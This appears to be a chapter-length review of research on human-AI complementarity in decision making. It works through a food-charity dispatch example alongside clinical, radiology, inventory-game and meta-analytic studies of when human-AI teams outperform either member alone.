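Suppose the dispatcher and the assistant each predict whether a site will use a load before it spoils, and the charity later checks 100 of these predictions. The table gives two possible results.

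| | Mostly separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 70 | 78 |
| Only the dispatcher right | 10 | 2 |
| Only the assistant right | 15 | 7 |
| Neither right | 5 | 13 |
| Dispatcher's total | 80 | 80 |
| Assistant's total | 85 | 85 |

In the first column, the dispatcher and the assistant disagree 25 times. If the team keeps every answer they agree on and chooses the right answer in a share q of the disagreements, it gets 70 + 25q predictions right. The team beats the dispatcher when q is above 0.4 and the assistant when q is above 0.6. When q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI has helped the dispatcher, but there is no complementarity because the team doesn't beat the assistant.

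Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 82.5, halfway between the two members. Always following the assistant gives a q of 0.6, because the assistant is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements. To beat the assistant, the team has to recognise some of the cases where it is wrong without overruling it too often when it is right. A team that resolved every disagreement correctly would reach 95.

In the second column the dispatcher and the assistant are as accurate as before, but they mostly make the same mistakes. They disagree only nine times, so the team gets 78 + 9q right. To beat the better member's 85, q has to exceed 7/9, or about 0.78, and even a perfect referee reaches only 87. The totals of 80 and 85 are the same in both columns, so the charity needs a record of who was right on which case to tell the two situations apart.

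### Why fixed weights fail

Donahue and colleagues studied teams that give each member a weight. They sort cases into types. If the human's average loss on one type is h and the AI's is a, the team's loss on that type is (1 − w)a + wh, where w is the human's weight. In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and loss is the average error in grades. There are two equally common types of record.

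| | Doctor | AI | Doctor's weight | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | **0.45** |

The team beats both members because it relies mostly on the AI for the first type of case and mostly on the doctor for the second. If it gave them equal weight in every case, its loss would be 0.625, halfway between theirs. Any constant weight gives a loss between those of the two members, so complementarity is impossible without varying the weight. It is also impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

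If the AI has the lower average loss, Donahue and colleagues show that the team beats both members exactly when

(H − A) × average w < Cov(w, δa − δh)

H and A are the average losses of the human and the AI, and each δ is the difference between a member's loss on one type of case and that member's average loss. The left side is the loss added by giving weight to the weaker member. The covariance on the right measures how well the weights follow the members' relative strengths. For the doctors, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the team's average loss is 0.05 lower than the AI's.

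Suppose the doctor's losses were instead 1 and 0.5, and the AI's 0.35 and 0.65. Their average losses stay the same, but each member's loss now varies less between the two types of case. With the same weights as in the table, the right side falls to 0.1 and the team does slightly worse than the AI. However, a team can beat both members even when they do worse on the same type of case. Donahue and colleagues give another example in which both have higher losses on the first type than on the second, and the team's loss is 0.45.

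These results assume that the team's loss on each type of case lies between its members' losses. This is reasonable when the team chooses between two answers. When the team averages numbers, its members' errors can partly cancel, which is how Bates and Granger could combine two forecasts with fixed weights and get a better forecast than either.

The model also implies that a team that beats both members can't improve on the human for every type of case. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the human on every type, and then the team couldn't beat the AI. In the table, the loss on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the AI. A team that always chose the better member would avoid this increase but still wouldn't improve on the doctor for type 2. This raises a fairness problem, especially if the types match groups of people, such as patients of different ethnicities.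 A group whose records are a mixture of both types can still benefit on average.

### No free lunch

It seems natural to let each member say how confident it is and follow the more confident one. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule of this kind is safe in every situation. Their theorem applies when:

- the question has two possible answers, and only the number of errors counts;
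- each member gives a calibrated probability, so that when it says 75%, the answer is "yes" 75% of the time;
- the team turns these probabilities into an answer by a fixed rule, which uses no other information and no chance.

Under these conditions, any rule that never does worse than the *least* accurate member must in effect always follow the same member. It can make an exception only when another member is completely certain. (If the chosen member says exactly 50%, the rule has to give the same answer every time.)

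A small example built with their method shows what goes wrong. A doctor and an AI separately estimate the chance of a tumour for each of 18 scans.

| Scans | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Healthy | 33% | 75% |
| 1 | Tumour | 33% | 100% |
| 6 | Tumour | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | Healthy | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | Tumour | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | Tumour | 75% | 100% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives eight scans a 75% chance of showing a tumour, and six of them do. Each gets 15 scans right alone. Following the more confident of the two gets only 14 right, and so does averaging their estimates.

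The errors come from the four scans where one member estimates 33% and the other estimates 75%. The 75% estimate is correct on average over all the scans that receive it, but these four are all healthy. A team with records of past cases could learn this pattern and get all 18 right.

Complementarity is therefore still possible under the theorem, but knowing how reliable each member is alone isn't enough to guarantee it. The team also needs data on how the members' answers are correlated, or some other reason to trust a particular rule. For example, the jury theorem's guarantee depends on the assumption that the members' errors are independent.

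The exception for certainty suggests a cautious way to divide the work, in which one member makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. In the example, following the doctor unless the AI is certain gives 16 correct answers, more than either gets alone. But a calibrated member who claims to be certain is never wrong, and few real people or AI systems meet that standard.

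The theorem is also narrower than its name suggests. If the team reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the two members' probabilities never does worse than the worse member. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of more than two possible answers. The theorem also doesn't cover a dispatcher who re-examines a case after seeing the assistant's answer, since she is then using more than the two probabilities.

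### Shared errors and self-knowledge

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to calculate how much overlap between the members' errors is too much. They measured overlap by the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the members are always wrong together. In the charity's 100 predictions, the correlation is 0.14 in the first column and 0.70 in the second.

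Their other main quantity is metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Without such information, the best a team can do when its members disagree is to always follow the more accurate one. Guo and colleagues argue that above some threshold of correlation, even confidence doesn't help, because the members then disagree mostly when both are close to guessing.

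This is plausible in outline, but the formulas are unreliable. The simple formula for the correlation threshold is meant for members who are right about half the time. For accuracies of 80% and 85%, it gives 3.15, although no correlation can exceed 1. Another formula, for the best accuracy a team can reach, gives 75% for two members who guess independently at random, but no way of combining random guesses does better than 50%.

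The data fit the general idea better than they fit the formulas. Guo and colleagues paired people's answers to image-recognition questions with those of AI models. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, while those above it gained 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when the two members differed more in metacognitive sensitivity. However, the paper reports 4,000 pairs from 145 people and 20 models, which could form only 2,900 different pairs.

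### Reliance patterns

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, take a simpler approach. They record whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right or wrong, which gives eight "reliance patterns". Four of these cover disagreements. Here is one way the charity's 25 disagreements could turn out:

| Dispatcher | Assistant | Final decision | Cases |
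| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 7 |

The team sides with the dispatcher 13 times, and she is right in 6 of them. It sides with the assistant 12 times, and the assistant is right in 8.

"Human Correction" means that when the team follows the human against the AI, the human is right more often than wrong. This condition fails here because the dispatcher is right 6 times and wrong 7 times in such cases. "Algorithmic Correction" means that when the team follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than wrong. This condition holds because the assistant is right 8 times and wrong 4 times. If the team never overrules an answer that both members gave, it achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold. This team gets 84 predictions right, more than the dispatcher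 but fewer than the assistant.

The proof only requires counting. Compared with the assistant alone, the team gains the 6 cases where the dispatcher rightly overruled it and loses the 7 where she wrongly did so. Compared with the dispatcher alone, the team gains 8 cases and loses 4. In this example, Human Correction holds exactly when q is above 0.6. The charity therefore can't use the theorem to predict which teams will succeed, but it can use it to see what to fix. This dispatcher should overrule the assistant less often, or get better at choosing when to.

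If the team sometimes overrules an answer its members share, the net gain from each kind of correction must exceed the net loss from overruling such answers.

The example also shows that a team can fail to beat the assistant even when its human member uses advice sensibly. The dispatcher accepts the assistant's correct advice more often than she rejects it, 8 times to 7, and rejects its wrong advice more often than she accepts it, 6 times to 4. Campagner and colleagues call this appropriate reliance.

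Peng and colleagues' theorem covers rules that use each member's probability for every case. Campagner and colleagues, who present their result as a way round the theorem, describe it as covering rules based only on each member's overall accuracy, which is much less information. Their result gets around the theorem because it lets the decision also depend on the situation, such as a broken fridge.

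### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of medical decisions. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, compare the share of disagreements that the clinicians resolved correctly with the share needed to beat both members. (The needed share assumes that clinicians never overrule a shared answer, which they occasionally did.)

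| Study | Clinicians | AI | Together | Resolved correctly | Needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 55% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% | 68% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 56% | 57% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | **88%** | 86% | 52% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | **84%** | 58% | 55% |
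| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | **80%** | 69% | 58% |

The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but only three show complementarity. In those three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and in the other four the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They say a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so the team doesn't benefit from what those people know.

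The counts don't support that explanation. In all four unsuccessful studies, the clinicians kept their own answer in most disagreements with the AI, from 68% of the time for ECGs to 87% for knee scans. With the knee scans, they kept their own answer 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases. The clinicians overruled the AI too often, or at least in the wrong cases.

A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is harder to beat. It is right in more of the disagreements, so clinicians have to resolve a larger share of them correctly to beat it. They needed 68% for ECGs, while 55% would have been enough in the colitis study. To show that a strong AI also makes people passive, researchers would have to give similar clinicians AIs of different accuracy and compare how often the clinicians overrule them.

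The successes also warrant some caution. The large gain for spinal X-rays comes from only 288 decisions. In 16 of those, the final decision was wrong even though the clinician and the AI had both been right at first. In the colitis study, clinicians who had made a mistake rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it. The team still beat both its members because the clinicians were usually right when they overruled the AI.

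### Where separate errors come from

A human and an AI can make different mistakes because they have different information or different abilities, a distinction Ferrario and colleagues attribute to Hemmer and colleagues. The dispatcher's phone call about the broken fridge gives her information that the assistant lacks. The two differ in ability when the assistant finds a pattern in thousands of deliveries that she could miss after reading the same records.

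Both kinds of difference can reduce the overlap between errors, but extra information also makes it easier to decide whom to follow. The dispatcher knows that the assistant hasn't been told about the fridge, so she has a specific reason to overrule it. If two members see the same scan but notice different things, they may not know which of them is wrong. A difference in information is therefore more likely to raise q as well as the ceiling.

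### More than two members

Most of this theory assumes one person and one AI, but real decisions often involve more. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, represents a larger team as a tree that shows whose predictions get combined first. The order can change the result. Suppose the dispatcher, a driver and the assistant predict that a shelter will use 20, 40 and 60 crates, respectively. If the dispatcher and the driver average their predictions first, and that average is then averaged with the assistant's prediction, the result is 45. If the driver and the assistant average theirs first, and the dispatcher's is added in the same way, the result is 35.

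A team that uses weighted averages can make up for a change of order by changing the weights. Under the second order, it gets 45 again if the assistant has two-thirds of the weight in the first step and the dispatcher has a quarter in the second. A charity that rearranges who talks to whom should also reconsider how much weight each member gets.

Ferrario also proposes a stricter standard, which compares the team with whichever member did best on each case instead of, as is usual, the member that did best over all cases. In the first column of the charity's example, the team then has to beat 95 instead of 85. No team can do this by choosing between its members' answers, because its choice can't be better than the best of them.

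Averaging two predictions of a quantity can pass the stricter test. If the shelter will use 40 crates, predictions of 30 and 48 average to 39, which is closer to 40 than either prediction. But a compromise between two probabilities for a yes-or-no question can't pass. If a patient has a tumour and the members say 60% and 80%, any value between the two is further from the truth than 80%.

The team can escape this limit by giving an estimate outside the range of its members' estimates. Suppose tumours and healthy scans are equally common and the two estimates rest on independent evidence. The members' odds of a tumour are then 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. If the scan turns out to be healthy, 86% is a worse answer than either member's estimate.

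Ferrario thinks the stricter standard may suit medicine and other fields where individual errors matter a lot. It is useful for measuring how much a team could still improve. But it seems too demanding as a test of success, because nobody can choose the best member for each case without already knowing the answers. A team that gets 94 predictions right, when its members get 80 and 85, fails Ferrario's test but would be very valuable to the charity.

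### Is complementarity worth measuring?

One objection is that complementarity only describes past decisions, so an update to the AI may make the result irrelevant. It also doesn't measure how accurate the team is, so two very poor predictors can achieve complementarity by being slightly less poor together. And it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the resources needed to achieve it.

Ferrario and colleagues accept all of this but think the measure still has a use. They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. A patient can't check a diagnosis herself, but she can have good reason to accept it if the clinician and the AI work together reliably. Past complementarity is some evidence that they do, because it suggests each has been catching the other's mistakes.

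On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the AI is perfect, nobody can improve on it, but a person who always follows it is still part of a reliable process. To show that complementarity is not sufficient, Ferrario and colleagues describe a student who checks an error-prone chatbot's mathematics against his textbooks, while the chatbot sometimes catches his mistakes. They do better together than either does alone, but a friend who copies the student's homework has only weak grounds for trusting it. Other evidence of reliability includes tests under realistic conditions, staff training and checks after each update.

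To deal with cost, they subtract it from the gain:

net gain = reduction in loss − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest reduction in loss that an organisation would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose the charity's team makes 10 errors in 100 predictions, where the assistant alone would make 15, and working together takes two extra minutes per prediction. The charity then avoids 5 errors for 200 extra minutes, or 40 minutes per error. This is worthwhile if it is willing to work up to 50 extra minutes to avoid an error, but not if its limit is 20. In another of their examples, a forensic laboratory doesn't make complementarity a goal because its examiner gains little from extra rounds with a voice-recognition tool and has to document each one thoroughly for court.

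The reply is convincing about cost and the limits of a single measure, but less convincing about why the patient should believe her diagnosis. She needs to know how often the team is right, and a team that is right 95% of the time deserves the same confidence whether the AI alone would score 90% or 96%. The comparison is more useful to the hospital, which has to decide whether to involve both the clinician and the AI.

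## How often complementarity occurs and how to design for it

On average, people do better with an AI's help than without it, but not as well as whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by combining 370 comparisons between people alone, an AI alone and the two together, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

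The human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23, a drop that would take a typical performer from the 50th percentile to about the 41st. The shortfall depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was stronger.

| Comparisons | Team minus better member | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
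| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Decision tasks ask people to choose from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks ask them to produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 comparisons came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

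As in the clinical studies, a more accurate AI is harder to beat, which explains part of the difference between the last two rows. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same screen, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have achieved by always following it.

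The accuracy figures fit that suspicion. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the bird-watchers resolved about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, and they needed 61% for the team to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. On the same assumption, the people reading reviews needed a higher share, 69%, but they were also worse at choosing and resolved only about 60% correctly.

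Complementarity sometimes occurs, even though the 2024 average is below zero. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues of 53 articles that reported scores for people alone, the algorithm alone and people with the algorithm's help. People with the algorithm's help scored highest in 16 of them. The 2024 average mostly reflects one way of working together, because in more than 95% of the systems the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision.

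### Studies of generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by late October 2026. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the pattern isn't limited to older systems. The evidence that teams are getting worse is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

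Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI working alone. In the other 91%, the team could have done worse than the AI without anyone noticing.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different family checked separate samples and agreed with 90% of the first-round selections and 83% of the final ones. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These checks are small for such a large analysis. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so results from the newest models will be added late.

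Teams did better, even compared with their stronger member, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps. But the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from others in other ways. The benefit of dividing the work is therefore more a hypothesis worth testing than an established result.

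### An inventory game that people and AI won together

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), Baek, Fu and colleagues had 69 volunteers in a classroom play a game in which they decided each period how many units of a product to order, without knowing future demand or exactly when orders would arrive. The score was profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand and never holding leftover stock.

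A standard formula recommends an order based on past demand. A language model can consider that recommendation along with the product description, the calendar and anything unusual. Participants played three products, each with a different kind of help.

| Who places the order | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
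| Language model with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasons | **0.534** |

To assess complementarity, the researchers compare 0.534 with 0.484. They calculated 0.484 by taking the better of the person and the language model for each product and then averaging, which is why it is slightly above the model's 0.482.

The "human alone" in this comparison is the person in the second row, who has already seen the formula's recommendation. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because companies commonly work this way. The comparison shows that adding a language model to an existing process helped, but nobody measured how people did without any help. They would probably have scored below 0.466, since the formula does calculations that are hard to do in your head. However, for one product, the formula kept counting orders that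 never arrived as stock on the way, so it may have misled people there.

The average could also rise without anyone beating both baselines, if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. No participant played the same product both with and without the model, so the researchers compared groups. Suppose the better of a person's own score and the model's would be at most 0.5 for 70% of people, but only 30% of those working with the model score that low. Then at least 40% must have beaten both baselines. Using this method, the researchers estimated that at least 60% of people did so for one product, 30% for another and 36% for the third.

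The two lower figures are somewhat doubtful. With about 20 people in each group, chance would typically produce a bound of 10% to 20% even if the collaboration helped nobody. And the average gain was clearly positive only for the first product.

People seem to have helped by noticing things the model missed. They raised their orders after sudden jumps in demand, ordered fewer blazers in summer and spotted lost orders. The language model improved on the formula in the same ways, so people and the model reasoned similarly but made partly different mistakes. The study used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and a stronger model might leave people less to correct.

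### Why radiologists misused good predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied experts on a task closer to their usual work by asking 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. For each disease, they gave their own probability and recommended for or against treatment or follow-up.

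Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each one's results across experimental conditions. Most saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' cases in all four, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the average judgement of five experienced specialists.

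The AI was given only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to those predictions but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they didn't combine it well with the AI's predictions. The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and made them less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability.

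Extra information can't make someone's decisions worse on average if she uses it correctly. To find the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × weight of the AI's evidence + d × log odds before

The weight is the logarithm of how much more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if she doesn't. For someone who updates correctly, b and d are both 1, and the weight includes only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists underweighted the AI's evidence, with b below d, which the researchers call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

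Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. The AI's prediction is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. But the prediction is mostly based on the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives 43%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies by 9 and gets 82%. If she treats it as independent but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she multiplies by 3 and gets 60%. If she orders follow-up above 50%, she now makes the wrong decision, though she would have made the right one without the AI. Half weight without the double-counting would give 38%, and she would still decide correctly.

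In this model, automation neglect reduces how much the AI helps but never makes a decision worse. Double-counting can make decisions worse, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more wouldn't solve the problem. They had already received training on the AI, including 50 example cases.

Even the potential gain was modest. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would rank a random sick patient above a random healthy one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The AI was an academic model from 2019, and part of the experiment ran in early 2022, according to its registration, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023). The updating mistakes may persist with newer models, because they concern how people treat a number from a machine.

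### Letting the AI defer

If people combine evidence badly, one solution is to avoid asking them to do it. In learning to defer, an algorithm learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Developers need past cases with known answers and a record of people's decisions on them. The result is a rule s(x), which is 1 if a person decides case x and 0 if the AI does. The developer chooses the rule that minimises the average of

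s(x) × (human's expected loss on x + cost of her time) + (1 − s(x)) × AI's expected loss on x

A case therefore goes to the person when her expected loss, including the cost of her time, is lower than the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues also consider sending the case to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In the following invented example, an error costs $100 and a reading costs $10. The last three columns show errors per 100 scans in each group.

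| AI's probability of disease | Share of scans | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 60% | **1** | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 30% | 30 | **18** | 22 |
| High | 10% | **8** | 12 | 9 |

For a scan in the middle group, the AI alone costs $30 in errors. The radiologist alone costs $28, which includes $18 in errors and $10 for her time. Showing her the AI's prediction raises the total to $32, so she should read these scans without it, and the AI should decide the rest. This system makes 6.8 errors per 100 scans, compared with 9.0 for the radiologist alone and 10.4 for the AI alone, so it achieves complementarity even though the radiologist never sees the AI's predictions.

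If an error cost less than about $83, letting the AI decide every case would be cheaper. If training reduced the radiologist's errors in the middle group from 22 to 12 when she works with the AI, she should see its prediction for that group. Agarwal and colleagues reach similar conclusions from their data. The best policy sends most patients to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, but it would send many more to a radiologist with AI if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

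In principle, the best deferral rule never does worse than the better member, because it could send every case to that member. But developers have to estimate who is better from imperfect records. A charity that sends its yoghurt to the pantry never learns whether the shelter would have used it. People may also change once the system is running. A radiologist who gets only unclear scans may read them more carefully, or she may lose practice with ordinary ones.

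### Offering a shortlist

The AI rules out some answers to a case and gives the person a list of the plausible ones, called a prediction set, to choose from. Suppose a doctor has to choose among ten diagnoses and gets 80% right without help. Here are three invented settings for the length of the list.

| List | Contains the right diagnosis | Doctor then picks it | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
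| Long | 99% | 83% | 82% |
| Medium | 95% | 91% | **86%** |
| Short | 85% | 97% | 82% |

A long list rules out few wrong answers, but a short one too often leaves out the right answer. Developers commonly set the cutoff with a method called conformal prediction, which uses past cases to make the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate. This guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones. The rate is also an average across cases, so the lists could miss a rare disease much more often than a common one.

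If the doctor has to choose from the AI's shortlist, she doesn't need to judge how far to trust the AI, but she can't correct it when the right diagnosis is missing. If she may go outside the list, she has to make that judgement. Shortlists are most useful when there are many possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a shortlist is the same as deferral, because a list with one answer leaves the decision to the AI and a list with both leaves it to the doctor.

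### Advice designed around the response

An algorithm's best guess isn't necessarily its most useful advice. McLaughlin and Spiess model an algorithm that can recommend "yes", recommend "no" or stay silent. If the algorithm stays silent or the person doesn't comply with its recommendation, she makes her own decision. Advice therefore improves the result only when she would have been wrong and is willing to listen, so the designer should study her mistakes as well as the outcomes.

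Suppose 100 loads look identical in the data available to the charity's algorithm, and a shelter would use 55 of them in time. The algorithm's best guess for each load is "send". The dispatcher is too optimistic. Without advice, she sends 90 loads, of which the shelter uses 48, and holds back 10, of which it would have used 7. She is right 51 times, counting the 3 loads she correctly holds back.

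If the algorithm recommends "send" and the dispatcher always complies, she is right 55 times. If it instead recommends "don't send", she complies only for the 30 loads she already doubted, 25 of which would have spoiled. She fixes 25 mistakes, makes 5 new ones and is right 75 times. The best recommendation here is the opposite of the algorithm's best guess, because only the dispatcher can tell which loads are doubtful.

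McLaughlin and Spiess tested the general idea with an online experiment in which people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, either unaided or with help from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. People using it did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms could have done alone.

To design such advice, developers have to either vary recommendations at random and observe how people respond, or make assumptions about compliance, such as that a recommendation never pushes someone toward the opposite choice. Responses also depend on the whole pattern of advice. A dispatcher who keeps seeing "don't send" may begin to ignore it, and if she discovers that it isn't the algorithm's actual estimate, she may stop trusting the algorithm altogether. Giving her no recommendation when she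 knows better has similar advantages and doesn't mislead her.

### Explanations and confidence displays

A more common approach is to show people how confident the AI is or why it chose its answer, and let them decide. Confidence is usually a percentage, and an explanation may be a highlighted region of an image or a few sentences of reasons. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. In the 2026 one, teams with explanations had a larger advantage over people working alone, but this result is exploratory and doesn't show that the teams outperformed the better of the person and the AI.

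To help a team choose between two answers, an explanation has to be more convincing when the AI is right than when it is wrong. A fluent language model can produce plausible reasons for both right and wrong answers. The inventory players may have had an advantage because they could check some of the reasons themselves. For example, if the model's reason is that an order is on its way, a player can see that it should have arrived three weeks ago. A radiologist can't check a 60% probability of disease in the same way, and the X-ray study suggests that seeing it may make her do worse.

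### A framework for the whole team

These methods mostly deal with a single decision. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) look at the whole team. They start from research on collective intelligence and from three mental processes that a team has to share: reasoning, memory and attention. They then consider what affects a team's success, including who is on it, how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability, whether members understand each other's roles, how they train and how the task is structured.

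Their design principles are easier to follow with the food charity in mind:

- Define goals and constraints, such as feeding people without neglecting any district.
- Divide roles, for example by letting the assistant estimate demand while the dispatcher handles exceptions.
- Direct attention and questioning, so that the assistant flags unusual loads and the dispatcher can ask why.
- Build shared knowledge, so that a phone call about a broken fridge reaches the next dispatcher and the assistant.
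- Keep training people and evaluating the team.

The framework is a useful checklist that includes goals and accountability, which the accuracy experiments leave out. But it doesn't specify how much each principle contributes or what to do when two conflict. For example, giving the dispatcher more warnings directs her attention to more problems but leaves less attention for each. The deferral rule is much narrower, but you can calculate when it will fail.

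### Does complementarity last as AI improves?

As an AI becomes more accurate, people have less room to improve on it. Suppose the dispatcher is right 80% of the time, the assistant is now right 99% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. By correcting the assistant, she could raise accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. To beat the assistant alone, the team would have to resolve more than 96% of disagreements correctly, compared with 59% when the assistant was right 85% of the time.

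The evidence could mean that complementarity is a stage that ends once the AI is clearly better. Teams in the 2024 analysis did worst where the AI was stronger than the human, and the average shortfall persists with generative AI. Most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI. In the inventory game, the language model scored slightly lower with occasional human guidance than without it, although the difference could be due to chance.

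People may also stop correcting the AI as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, after a hospital system introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have become less willing to challenge it. Agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show whether the radiologist or the tool was right about the 12% still rejected.

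The other reading is that most experiments tested a poor way of working together. If the AI advises and the person always decides, she can replace the AI's correct answers with wrong ones as well as fix its mistakes. A good deferral rule avoids this, and needs only a recognisable group of cases where she does better than the AI. Such a group can still exist after the AI's average accuracy improves a lot, if she has information the AI lacks.

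How long a person's advantage over an AI lasts depends on what the person knows that the AI doesn't. The radiologists' advantage was the clinical history, which hospitals keep from the AI mainly for practical and privacy reasons. Giving the AI access to the records would probably remove much of that advantage. An advantage that comes from physical access may last longer. The dispatcher can ask someone to open the fridge or look at the yoghurt. A sensor could do some of this, but the charity would have to foresee which facts will matter.

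Responsibility is a different kind of advantage. Patients may reasonably want a doctor who can answer for a diagnosis, and the law may require one, however accurate the AI becomes. But being responsible doesn't make the doctor more accurate. If a hospital keeps a doctor in charge and the team makes two more errors per 1,000 scans than the AI alone, the hospital should decide openly whether to accept those extra errors for the sake of accountability.

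The first reading is more convincing for tasks where the AI sees everything the person sees and is already more accurate, and the second for tasks where people keep getting information from outside the system. A hospital can find out which applies by running each new version of the AI alone on past cases with known outcomes and comparing its results with the team's decisions. This takes few resources and puts no patient at risk, yet more than nine in ten comparisons in the 2026 analysis lacked a score for the AI alone.

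## When agreeing with people helps or harms the joint result

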